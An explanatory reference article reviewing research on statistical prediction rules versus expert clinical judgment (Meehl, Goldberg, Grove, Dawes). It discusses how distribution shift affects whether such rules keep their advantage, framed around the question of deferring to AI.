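# Does the evidence that statistical rules beat expert judgment support deferring to AI when conditions change?

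## What the clinical-versus-actuarial studies compared and found

Clinical-versus-actuarial studies compare how well professionals and simple formulas use facts about a person to predict, for example, whether a student will pass or a prisoner will reoffend. The psychologist Paul Meehl opened the modern debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which collected the existing studies. In nearly all of them, the formula did as well as the professionals or better. Most comparisons since then have had the same result.

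People now cite this record as a reason to defer to artificial intelligence (AI), that is, to adopt an AI system's answer without weighing it against their own judgment of the case. But the studies tested particular rules on particular kinds of case, and how far their results apply when conditions change depends on what the researchers compared.

### The question Meehl asked

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, compare two ways of combining data already collected on a person, such as test scores, interview ratings and life history, into a prediction.

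Clinical judgment means that a person combines the information in their head, perhaps after discussing the case with colleagues. The name comes from the psychological clinic, but it also covers judgments by parole boards and admissions deans. A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure, good or bad, that always turns the same data into the same prediction. It may be an equation, a table, a computer program or a simple tally of points. An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule based on measured relations between the data and past outcomes. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives eligibility for a tax credit as an example of a rule that is mechanical but not actuarial, since a computer can apply the income threshold but the threshold does not forecast anything from past cases.

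Some of the rules that did well against professionals were only partly actuarial. In 1941 Wittman drew up a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and set the weights by judgment after reading earlier studies. Several items were psychiatrists' interpretations of the patient. Grove and Meehl report that the scale correctly classified 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission and 85% of the 139 who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff correctly classified 52% and 49%. Since the items came from ordinary psychiatric examination, most of the scale's advantage presumably came from how it combined them.

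As Recht points out, Meehl's question covers only problems with a short list of possible outcomes and a fixed body of data, and Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. He found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion are. The earliest was Ernest Burgess's 1928 work on Illinois parolees. In all but one study, the statistical rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. In the conclusion, which Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl adds that all but one of the studies predicted essentially three things: success in training or schooling, reoffending, and recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl also warned that readers knew too little about the clinicians' skill, and that some researchers had fitted their equations to the same cases they then predicted.

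Sarbin's study of 162 first-year students at Minnesota is typical of the set. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Counselors, most of them with doctorates, had those two numbers plus further test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. The study measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the 73 men, the equation reached .45 and the counselors .35; for the 89 women, the equation reached .70 and the counselors .69. In 1954 Meehl saw no significant difference between the methods, but Grove and Meehl later described the men's result as a significant win for the equation. On either reading, the additional information did not make the counselors more accurate than the equation.

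### What makes a comparison fair

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl set out the conditions for a fair comparison in their 1989 article *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*. The expert and the rule should use the same data, and researchers should test the rule on new cases, because an equation fitted to a sample also fits the chance patterns in that sample.

One study in Meehl's book illustrates why a rule should be tested on new cases. Skilled readers rated several features of an initial interview, and a crude index of those ratings correlated .62 with clients' later progress. On 47 new cases the correlation fell to .52. The index still did far better than the readers, whose overall predictions from the same interviews had no validity.

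Many studies did not give the clinicians and the rule the same data. Grove and Meehl found that in most studies the clinicians had all the rule's information plus more, and that in no study did the rule have more than the clinicians. They argue that this imbalance can undermine only results that favor the clinicians. When clinicians do worse than the rule despite having more information, a lack of information can't be the reason.

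Testing a rule on fresh cases protects against mistaking chance for a pattern. But fresh cases usually come from the same population as the old ones, often from the same institution a little later, so the test can't show whether the pattern will hold if conditions change.

### Goldberg's test: neurosis or psychosis

The best-known single comparison uses the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that scores patients on separate scales. Meehl picked the task of telling psychotic from neurotic patients because it looked hard for a simple formula. Clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern across scales, which would make adding up individual scores work badly.

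Meehl gathered the profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, and 29 clinical psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had tried many possible rules and settled on a very simple one, which adds three scale scores, subtracts two others, and classifies the patient as psychotic if the result is 45 or more. On these new profiles, the rule was right 70% of the time. The judges averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%. Since 47% of the patients were psychotic, someone who answered "neurotic" every time would have been right 53% of the time.

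Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, breaks the results down by setting. The last three columns give correlations with the hospital's diagnosis.

| Setting | Profiles | Psychotic | Rule | Average judge | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 64% | .39 | .43 | .56 |
| B | 77 | 52% | .45 | .16 | .32 |
| C | 103 | 47% | .42 | .26 | .45 |
| D | 42 | 52% | .46 | .15 | .43 |
| E | 181 | 50% | .27 | .20 | .34 |
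| F | 166 | 43% | .42 | .20 | .33 |
| G | 200 | 37% | .56 | .43 | .55 |
| All | 861 | 47% | .44 | .28 | .39 |

The average judge beat the rule only in setting A, and only slightly. The best judge beat it in A, C and E, but the best judge varied from setting to setting, and nobody could have identified that person in advance. Goldberg labels the samples from B, D and E uncontaminated, which normally means that the people who made the official diagnoses had not used the test scores. The rule's average lead is larger in those three settings than in the other four, so contamination does not seem to explain the result.

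Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it. The sample included only patients whose hospitals had placed them clearly in one diagnostic category or the other, so it left out the ambiguous cases that clinicians also see. The rule's validity also varied widely between settings. It beat the average judge in six of the seven, but its correlation with the diagnosis in setting E was less than half that in setting G.

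Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe how researchers then tried to help the judges. Judges practiced on 300 more profiles, each with the correct diagnosis on the back, and repeated them until they had made about 4,000 practice judgments. None reached the rule's 70% on the test cases. Some judges were next given the rule's answer for each profile and told how accurate the rule was overall, and were free to follow it or not. Most improved a little, but none matched the rule, so each would have done better by always following it.

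Meehl's book describes an earlier study with a similar but less certain result. Melton had 14 counselors forecast the grades of 543 new students. Counselors who knew the equation's prediction tended to be less accurate than the equation, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance. With the table of predictions, the weaker counselors improved enough to match the stronger ones. In both studies, people with access to the rule did better than people without it but worse than the rule alone.

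### What the meta-analyses add

Single studies can mislead, so later researchers pooled them. The largest effort is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove, David Zald and colleagues, which Grove and Meehl described before its full publication. The team looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of human behavior or health-related outcomes. They excluded studies in which the two sides judged different people, since one side might have had easier cases, and studies in which each side had information the other lacked. That left 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on topics from medical diagnosis to parole violation and business bankruptcy.

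For each study, the team took the median difference between human and mechanical accuracy, converted it to a common scale, and counted a difference of at least .1 as a win. The rule won in 64 studies, the clinician won in 8, and 64 were roughly ties. Grove and Meehl's conversion puts the threshold at about ten percentage points in the middle of the range, equivalent to 50% correct for the clinician against 60% for the rule, or to correlations of .50 against .57, though Recht describes it as about five points. Grove and colleagues report that the rule was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis.

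Grove and colleagues found that rules had a modest advantage, averaging about 10% in accuracy. In nearly half of the studies, rules and experts were about equally accurate, so "rules beat experts" is a loose summary of the evidence. Grove and Meehl would favor the rule in those cases because it is usually cheaper, which is reasonable but is an argument about cost rather than accuracy.

Grove and Meehl examined the eight exceptions for a kind of problem at which people excel, but found no obvious feature in common. They attributed the exceptions to sampling error together with the clinicians' extra information. Experience and years of training made almost no difference to how well people did against the rule.

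Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) did a similar analysis of predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research, which yielded 92 effect sizes. In the most rigorous subset of 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Recht reports that 52% of those 48 favored the statistical method, 38% were comparable and 10% favored the clinician. This is close to Grove's result, but it is not an independent confirmation because the two literatures overlap. Ægisdóttir and colleagues also found that the gap varied with the type of prediction, the setting that supplied the data and the amount of information available.

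The advantage can be larger in hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. Predictions correlated .44 with later job performance when an applicant's data were combined mechanically, and .28 when experts combined them. The mechanical and expert correlations were .58 and .48 for grade averages, and .47 and .46 for other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree. With the strictest correction for overfitting, the mechanical advantage disappeared on two of the five outcomes but did not reverse on any. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer hires three applicants in ten, relying on experts to combine the data can reduce the number of correct decisions the selection system adds by about a quarter.

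The early evidence that risk assessment tools predict criminal offending better than unstructured judgment was weaker than its reputation suggested. When Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, they found that none had directly compared the two. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions in place of actual predictions. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024), a later preregistered meta-analysis limited to direct comparisons, covers 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments. It supports the older conclusion with much better evidence, finding that the tools' total scores were significantly more accurate than unstructured judgments.

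Medical diagnosis is an exception to the pattern. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 31 studies in which doctors and a rule judged the same patients, for 13 conditions. It included only studies that tested the rule on a population that differed in time, place or type of patient from the one used to develop it. Out of 46 comparisons, the rule missed fewer cases of disease than doctors did in 2, about as many in 36, and more in 8. No rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients of the disease in any comparison.

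Rules and doctors sometimes performed about equally well at diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Among 7,940 emergency patients, a points tally called the Wells score detected 68% of the clots, and doctors' own estimates detected 69%. The score correctly cleared 72% of the patients without a clot, and the doctors cleared 70%. In another study, the PERC rule detected 96% of clots and doctors detected 71%, but the rule cleared only 25% of the patients without a clot, compared with 69% for doctors. Sanders and colleagues think most such differences reflect different thresholds for calling a patient sick.

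This review does not show that rules lose their advantage outside the populations they were developed on, because it contains no matching set of comparisons on those populations. Another possible explanation is that the doctors recorded their findings in a structured way in 33 of the 46 comparisons, which may have made their judgment more consistent. But researchers who calculated the rule's result afterwards may have known the true diagnosis, which would have made the rule look more accurate than it was. The review does establish that a given rule will not necessarily have the average advantage found in Grove's collection in a new place.

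Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, point out that Grove's results come from medical and psychological decisions and may not extend to outcomes such as the weather or stock prices. Their own meta-analysis covers equations that imitate a human judge. These equations did better than the judge on average, but the difference varied widely between tasks. The equation's correlation was .19 lower than the judge's on one task and .73 higher on another.

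### The limits the authors stated

Dawes, Faust and Meehl wanted users of an actuarial rule to re-evaluate it periodically. They warned against applying a rule mindlessly in a new setting, because its weights are specific to the population they were derived from. Meehl had also acknowledged from the start that a clinician may notice a rare, decisive fact that the rule leaves out. For example, a rule that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema may not account for a broken leg.

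Later writers have sometimes been less cautious about changing conditions. Kuncel and colleagues consider the objection that jobs change and that an expert can adjust while an equation cannot. They reply, among other things, that the literature contains no empirical evidence of this happening. But a study can show such a failure only if it follows a rule through a change, and the usual design compares the two methods only once.

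### Terms for a change in conditions

Distribution shift is the statistical term for any difference between the cases used to develop a rule and the cases people now apply it to. The main kinds have different consequences. Suppose a rule predicts whether a hospital patient will be readmitted within a month. It gives patients under 70 a 10% chance and older patients a 30% chance, and both figures are correct at the hospital that developed it. That hospital has 800 younger and 200 older patients, so 80 younger and 60 older patients return, or 14% overall.

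Covariate shift means that the mix of cases changes while cases with the same data keep the same chance of the outcome. Suppose a second hospital has 200 younger and 800 older patients, and each age group has the same risk as at the first hospital. Then 20 younger and 240 older patients return, or 26% overall. That is nearly double the first hospital's rate, but the rule's figure for each age group remains correct. A crude measure of accuracy, the share of yes-or-no forecasts that are right, can still fall. Because neither age group has a risk above 50%, the best such forecast for every patient is "no", which is right for 86% of patients at the first hospital and 74% at the second.

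In concept shift, the chance of the outcome changes for cases with the same data. Suppose the first hospital starts a home-care program that cuts the older patients' risk from 30% to 15%. The patients' data look the same as before, so the rule still predicts 60 readmissions among the 200 older patients, but only 30 occur. Staff would need to count readmissions to detect the problem, because the patients' ages would not reveal it. Stationarity is the assumption that no such change happens over time.

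A change in how common a condition is can produce concept shift too. Imagine an MMPI rule that correctly identifies 70% of psychotic patients and 70% of neurotic ones in every clinic. In a clinic like Goldberg's setting A, where 64% of patients are psychotic, a patient the rule labels psychotic has an 81% chance of being psychotic. In a clinic like setting G, where 37% are psychotic, the chance is 58%. The rule is right 70% of the time in both clinics, so its hit rate doesn't reveal this difference.

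Researchers therefore measure two qualities of a score. Discrimination is how well the score ranks cases. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it. Suppose two patients who returned had scores of .8 and .4, and three who did not return had scores of .6, .3 and .1. There are six ways to pair a patient who returned with one who did not, and the patient who returned has the higher score in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or .83. Scores assigned at random would give an AUC of .5 on average.

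Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. In the same example, the five scores add up to 2.2 expected readmissions, close to the actual 2. Halving every score keeps the ranking and the AUC of .83 unchanged but lowers the expected readmissions to 1.1. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. If a rule gives half of the patients a 10% risk and the other half 50%, and the true rates are 20% and 40%, its average prediction of 30% is correct, but its individual predictions are too extreme. Regressing outcomes on those predictions gives a slope of .5, where the ideal is 1. Medical researchers usually run this regression on the log-odds scale and interpret the slope the same way.

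The correlations in the clinical-versus-actuarial literature miss much of this. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number does not change a correlation. Goldberg chose the measure partly because it set aside the judges' differing assumptions about how common psychosis was, which was sensible for comparing judges. A good correlation could be enough for a hospital that wanted only to see its riskiest patients first. A hospital that treated everybody above a 20% risk would also need to know whether about 20% of the patients given that risk still had the predicted outcome.

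## Why a fixed rule beats a judge, and which reasons need a stable population

Four advantages help explain why a rule often predicts better than a person who has the same facts. Any mechanical rule treats identical cases identically. If the rule is also actuarial, its weights come from measured outcomes, its predictions account for how common the outcome is, and the people who maintain it can correct it as new results come in. A rule stays consistent in any population, but the other three advantages depend to different degrees on the population staying stable.

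### Consistency

A clinician may reach different conclusions from the same file on different days. Goldberg reasoned that this random variation can only make predictions worse, and looked for a way to remove it while keeping what the clinician knew.

Goldberg returned to the 29 psychologists' ratings of the 861 MMPI profiles. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear equation that predicted that person's ratings from the patient's 11 scale scores. The fitting did not use the hospitals' diagnoses, so the equation could only reproduce the weight the psychologist tended to give each scale. When he checked both against the diagnoses, the equation was more accurate than the psychologist for 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%), with average correlations of .31 for the equations and .28 for the psychologists. Grove and Meehl later wrote that the equation was more accurate for every psychologist, but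 that was true only in setting G.

The advantage held up on new profiles. Equations built from half of the profiles won 86% of the comparisons on the other half, and equations built from a tenth won 72% on the rest.

Psychologists call this method bootstrapping. As *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains, the equation keeps the judge's linear knowledge of the task and assumes perfect consistency in using it. Goldberg worked out what a judge gains and loses by the exchange. A judge's correlation with the outcome equals

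G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the predictions of the best linear equation for it, and Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the predictions of the equation that imitates them. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, and C is the correlation between what the equations leave unexplained in the outcome and in the ratings. The imitating equation's correlation with the outcome is G × Rₑ. Using that equation in place of the judge avoids the loss of accuracy caused by an Rₛ below 1, but also loses whatever the second term added.

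For Goldberg's psychologists, the average values were .68 for G, .46 for Rₑ, .77 for Rₛ and .08 for C. Perfect consistency therefore raises the correlation by .072, but dropping the second term lowers it by .046, so the net gain is just under .03. This closes a small part of the gap between the average psychologist, at .28, and Goldberg's actuarial rule, at .44. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each profile, which also cancels individual errors, raised the correlation to .35. An equation fitted to those averages did slightly worse, at .33, presumably because little random error was left to remove.

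The effect is small but reliable. Grove and Meehl cite a review that found it in 15 studies of various prediction tasks. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that bootstrapping was more successful when the outcome was objective than when it was a test score or somebody's opinion.

A rule gives the same answer for the same data even when the population changes, but how much that consistency helps depends on the population. In setting E, the weights that the psychologists tended to use fitted the local patients badly (G was .24, compared with .77 in setting A). Applying those weights consistently added only about .03, while the second term contributed about .10, and the average psychologist beat the average equation by .20 to .13. If conditions changed so much that the weights pointed in the wrong direction, applying them more consistently would make the ranking of cases worse. Goldberg also quotes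 the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser's warning that an equation of this kind copies any misconception its judges share.

### Weights fitted to outcomes

To find out whether a judge is wrong about which facts matter, we have to compare the facts with outcomes. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study by Einhorn in which pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a type of cancer. They rated each slide on nine features they considered important, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had very little relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that weighted the nine feature ratings using survival times had a modest but significant relation. The pathologists' feature ratings contained useful information that their overall ratings did not combine well.

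A study of parole in Pennsylvania found a similar problem. Interviewers who had access to each prisoner's record rated the prisoner's prospects. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, and none of the interviewers' ratings correlated more than .06 with any of the outcomes. An equation using three facts from the record (the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) had a correlation of .22. The interviewers were better at judging how serious a new crime would be, with a correlation of .27, but a note of past heroin use had a correlation of .45.

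Dawes and colleagues divide a person's judgments into random variation, a part that a weighted sum of the data can reproduce, and a reliable remainder that may reflect intuition about patterns. In the research they review, only the second part is related to accuracy. Goldberg's psychologists are a slight exception, since the remainder of their judgments had a small positive relation to the diagnosis in six of the seven settings.

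Fitted weights depend on stationarity because they summarize how the data and the outcome were related in the past. If a new treatment changes which patients survive, the old weights will give misleading predictions for every patient. Covariate shift, a change in the mix of patients, is less of a threat because the weights stay correct if the equation has the right form. But if the equation uses a straight line to approximate a curved relation, the best line for older patients may differ from the best line for younger ones, so a change in the mix can make predictions somewhat less accurate. The exact weights may matter less than this suggests, because equal weights often predict nearly as well as fitted ones.

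### Base rates

An actuarial table also accounts for luck. Whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on which old friends he meets in his first few days out, as Dawes and colleagues point out, and nobody can know that in advance. Grove and Meehl argue that a clinician who predicts from a theory of the individual has to guess at such events. The table avoids this guess because it records how often the outcome happened among people who had both good and bad luck. When the data provide little information about a case, an actuarial prediction therefore stays close to the overall rate, while a clinician with a convincing story may be tempted to make an extreme prediction.

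Goldberg's comparison could not detect this advantage because it used correlations, and because the psychologists had to spread their ratings in a fixed pattern within each setting.

Of the four advantages, base rates are probably the most vulnerable to a change in conditions. If employers become more willing to hire former prisoners, reoffending may fall even though the prisoners' files look the same as before. But base rates are also the easiest to re-estimate. With 100 recent cases, a statistician can estimate a rate of 30% with a standard error of less than five percentage points, whereas re-estimating a long list of weights would take far more cases.

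Deciding which cases to count is harder. Grove and Meehl use Meehl's own chance of dying within a year as an example. An actuary could start with the rate for white men aged 75, raise it because Meehl had a damaged heart valve, lower it because he walked five miles a day, and raise it again because his heart muscle had thickened. Each figure would be a correct rate for some class of people. A narrower class describes Meehl better but contains fewer people, and ten yes-or-no facts create 1,024 classes. Counting only last year's cases likewise excludes obsolete ones but leaves a smaller sample.

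### Learning from recorded outcomes

Dawes and colleagues argue that people can revise a statistical model in light of its results, and that clinicians often receive no systematic feedback on their own judgments. This is their reply to the common objection that models are rigid, whereas people notice change and adapt. They doubt that many clinical psychologists look up their clients years later to check a prognosis. Those who do may remember their original forecast as more accurate than it was.

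Rubin analyzed three years of admissions to 82 law schools to find the best weights for undergraduate grades and admission-test scores at each school. He moved each school's weights part of the way toward the average for all schools, which kept some local information without relying entirely on one year's students. On new data, these compromise weights generally predicted better than either the school's own weights from the previous year or the overall average. A statistician who suspects that something changed on a particular date can also let the weights differ before and after that date and check whether this improves the predictions.

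People can learn from experience too, but the kind of feedback matters. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled studies of how people combine cues and found that the most effective feedback was information about the task itself.

Fitted weights require a stable relation between predictors and outcomes, while learning from outcomes requires only that the relation change slowly compared with the arrival of results. A rule for predicting reoffending within a year can't be updated with the result for a prisoner released today until the year is over, so even a well-maintained rule reflects conditions at least a year old. A parole officer, however, may hear about a new probation law on the day it passes. Dawes and colleagues would have the officer use that knowledge to revise the model rather than adjust predictions one at a time.

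Their reply holds only if somebody revises the rule. Recht notes that technology companies retrain their prediction systems constantly, while medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades. A score that nobody has revised is as rigid as the critics say, even if it would be easy to update.

### Recht's derivation

Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition once everyone agrees to evaluate predictions by their average score. The argument uses standard decision theory. Each person has recorded data, a prediction p, and a later outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring function S(p, y), chosen in advance, gives the loss for each prediction, and the forecaster with the lowest average loss wins.

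The next step is to group people by their data. Under Meehl's terms, people with identical data must receive the same prediction. Suppose that a group contains n of the N people, and that a share q of the group has the outcome. Its contribution to the average loss is

(n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

The rate q is the only fact about the group's outcomes in this expression. Each group adds to the total separately, so the forecaster can minimize the total by choosing the best p for each group. That choice depends only on the group's rate and the scoring function.

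The Brier score is a common choice of scoring function. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, (p − y)². The bracket then simplifies to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. The first reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q, so the best prediction for each group is its own outcome rate. Recht points out that the same is true of every proper scoring rule, meaning any score that forecasters optimize by stating the true probability.

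In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport used an example to attack statistical prediction. Suppose that 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. Allport denied that a particular delinquent from a broken home therefore has an 80% chance of reoffending, because that person is certain either to reoffend or not to. Under the Brier score, predicting .8 for everyone gives an average loss of .16. A clinician who follows Allport and predicts only 0 or 1 has an average loss equal to the share of wrong predictions, and so has to be right more than 84% of the time to do better. Predicting that everyone will reoffend is right only 80% of the time.

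Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of how to evaluate predictions determines the best way to make them. If the score counted correct yes-or-no answers, the best answer for Allport's group would be "yes" for everyone, which again depends only on the rate. Someone who rejects average scores can also reject the conclusion. Recht observes that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits to the individual that such scores leave out.

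The derivation identifies the best predictions in hindsight, when all the outcomes are known. A real rule has to use past rates in place of future ones, and Recht says explicitly that this works only if the new cases resemble the old. The derivation also doesn't show how far clinicians fall short of the best predictions. A clinician with a good sense of the rates would come close to the rule, which may explain the many studies that ended in a tie. Finally, the derivation assumes that no clinician can tell apart two people with identical recorded data. Recht, following Meehl, argues that if anyone claims to recognize exceptions, those guesses should be counted and scored like any others.

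Recht argues that if there is any sign that the rates will change, the statistician is entitled to the same information as the clinician and can adjust the rule. Recht adds that if the new outcomes are completely unlike past experience, neither the clinician nor the actuary has a basis for predicting them. Many changes fall between these cases, where nobody has adjusted the rule but the past is still a partial guide. The question then is whether the change reduces the rule's accuracy more than the person's.

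### An outdated rule against a noisy judge

Recht's derivation extends naturally to a changed population. The extension that follows is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented.

If the outcome rate among people with the same recorded data moves from q to r while the rule still predicts q, the rule's average Brier score for that group becomes r(1 − r) + (q − r)². A rule that predicted r would still score r(1 − r), so the excess loss from being out of date is (q − r)². For a whole population, the excess loss is the average squared gap between the old and new rates, with each group weighted by its current size.

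A judge's predictions vary among people with the same recorded data, because of random inconsistency or because the judge has noticed something the data leave out. Measured from the same starting point of r(1 − r), the judge's excess loss is

bias² + variance − 2 × covariance

The bias is the difference between the judge's average prediction for the group and the new rate r. The variance measures how much the judge's predictions spread out within the group. The covariance is positive if the judge tends to give higher predictions to the people who do go on to have the outcome, so it measures the judge's useful extra information. For a single group, the outdated rule is more accurate as long as

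(q − r)² < bias² + variance − 2 × covariance

For several groups, the same comparison applies to the averages of the two sides.

Suppose a rule predicts .30, and a judge's predictions for the same group have a standard deviation of .15 but contain no extra information. The judge's variance is .15², or .0225, and the covariance is zero. The table compares the rule with one judge whose average prediction is exactly right and another whose average is wrong by .15.

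| True rate now | Rule's excess loss | Unbiased judge's | Biased judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | 0 | .0225 | .045 |
| .20 | .01 | .0225 | .045 |
| .10 | .04 | .0225 | .045 |

If the rate falls to .20, the outdated rule still beats both judges. At .10, it loses to the unbiased judge but still beats the biased one. The unbiased judge overtakes the rule once the rate has moved by more than 15 percentage points, and the biased judge does after about 21.

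The judge in this example stays unbiased only if their average prediction falls with the rate from .30 to .10, which real judges may not manage. A judge who learned from the same past cases as the rule and has not noticed the change will still predict .30 on average. That judge's bias is as large as the rule's error, and random variation adds another .0225 to the judge's excess loss, however far the rate moves. If the rate rose to .90, for instance, the rule's excess loss would be .36 and the judge's .3825. Both would be useless, but the rule would still be slightly more accurate. A judge who notices the change and adjusts halfway becomes more accurate than the rule once the rate has moved by more than about 17 percentage points.

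Extra information can also determine whether the judge or the rule predicts better, even in a stable population. Suppose the true rate is still .30, and the judge divides the group in half and predicts .45 for one half and .15 for the other. The judge beats the rule by .0225 if the halves' true rates differ by those 30 points, and loses by the same amount if they are equal. The judge breaks even when the true difference is 15 points, half what the judge predicted.

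A change in conditions may make such information more valuable. For example, half of the group might join a new home-care program that cuts their risk from .30 to .10, without the data recording who has joined. The overall rate would fall to .20, and the rule's excess loss would be .01. A clinician who knows who has joined, and who predicts the right rate for each half on average, would have an excess loss of .0125 if each prediction also contained random error with a standard deviation of .15. The rule's loss would be slightly lower, even though only the clinician knows about the program. If the standard deviation were below about .14, the clinician's loss would be lower.

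It is hard to tell from the performance of fixed policies how much clinicians' extra information is worth. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, compare treatment guidelines with leaving the choice to clinicians, who see more about each patient but may use it badly. Suppose treatment A would cure 60% of patients and treatment B would cure 50%. Their analysis implies that clinicians free to choose could cure anywhere from 10% to 100% of patients. Both extremes are possible if 10% of patients respond to either treatment and everyone else responds to exactly one. Clinicians would then cure everyone if they always chose the right treatment, but only 10% if they always chose the wrong one. Finding where they fall in that range would require a record of their own choices and results.

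Covariate shift alone causes no excess loss if a rule has the correct rate for every group, but real rules estimate their rates from limited samples. When the true rate is .30 and the estimate comes from 21 cases, the expected squared error is .30 × .70 / 21, or .01. A rule that still predicted .30 after the true rate fell to .20 would have the same squared error. A rule can therefore lose accuracy when it is applied to a population with many people of a type that was rare in the original sample, even if the relation between data and outcome has not changed. Discarding old cases to keep a rule current also makes its estimates less precise, so it helps only if the old cases would have added more error than that.

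A shift therefore reverses the ranking only if the rule loses more accuracy than the person does, by more than the rule's original lead. Grove and Meehl make a similar point to clinicians who object that a published formula may not suit their patients. If a formula has been 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies, they write, losing 10% in a new clinic is unlikely to make it as inaccurate as the clinicians. This reply works for formulas with a large lead, but the average lead in the studies Grove collected was only about 10%. A loss of that size would leave a typical formula only as accurate as clinicians who had lost nothing.

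Grove and Meehl added that clinicians may also become less accurate when conditions change, because the weight they give to each piece of evidence comes from past training and experience too. They knew of no general finding on how long a formula's weights take to become seriously wrong, but they accepted that a major change, such as a new probation law, could require testing and updating the formula.

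## When simple weights survive a change of population

Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that a rule's weights are specific to the population they came from. But some rules have weights that nobody fitted to outcomes. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), calls these improper linear models. A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. It is proper if its weights are the ones that best predict known outcomes. Improper models may instead use weights that are equal, intuitive, random or chosen to match a judge's predictions, as in Goldberg's bootstrapping equations.

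### How well unfitted weights predict

Dawes first thought that bootstrapping worked because the equation captured a judge's valid principles without the judge's inconsistency. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes how he came to doubt this and asked a research assistant to try random weights. The assistant scaled each predictor so that higher values predicted a higher outcome, then drew the sizes of the weights at random 10,000 times for each task. Dawes and Corrigan published the results in 1974. The table shows correlations with the outcome for four of their five comparisons.

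| Prediction | Average judge | Equation imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (MMPI) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Illinois students' grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

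On average, random weights did about as well as the equations that imitated judges, or better. The judges' sense of how much each predictor mattered therefore seems to have added little beyond knowing its direction. Equal weights beat the average judge every time, although the admissions committee's .19 in the last row comes from only 23 students.

Equal weights beat fitted weights only in the student samples, which were small. The grade predictions used ten predictors and 90 students. On the MMPI task, which had 861 patients, fitted weights were clearly better. Dawes estimates that a sample needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do.

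Equal weights do well because moderate errors in the weights change the ranking of cases very little. If two predictors are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first double correlates .80 with one that counts the second double. Equal weights can also work when the true relation isn't linear. In the fifth comparison, experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and grayness in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three features still correlated .97 with that value, because the value rises with each feature.

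Later researchers disagreed about how widely to use simple weights. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew samples from large real and artificial datasets and checked which weights predicted best across the whole dataset. They recommended equal weights, or weights based on each predictor's own correlation with the outcome, for almost any case a social scientist is likely to face. But Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, found that ordinary regression weights predicted better in more realistic simulations.

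Grann and Långström (2007), in *Actuarial Assessment of Violence Risk*, compared ways of weighting ten risk factors for violent reconviction, using data on 404 people whom forensic psychiatrists had examined in Sweden. The methods ranged from a simple points scheme to a neural network. Weighting the factors did not improve the predictions, and the more sophisticated the method, the more accuracy it lost on cases outside the sample used to fit it.

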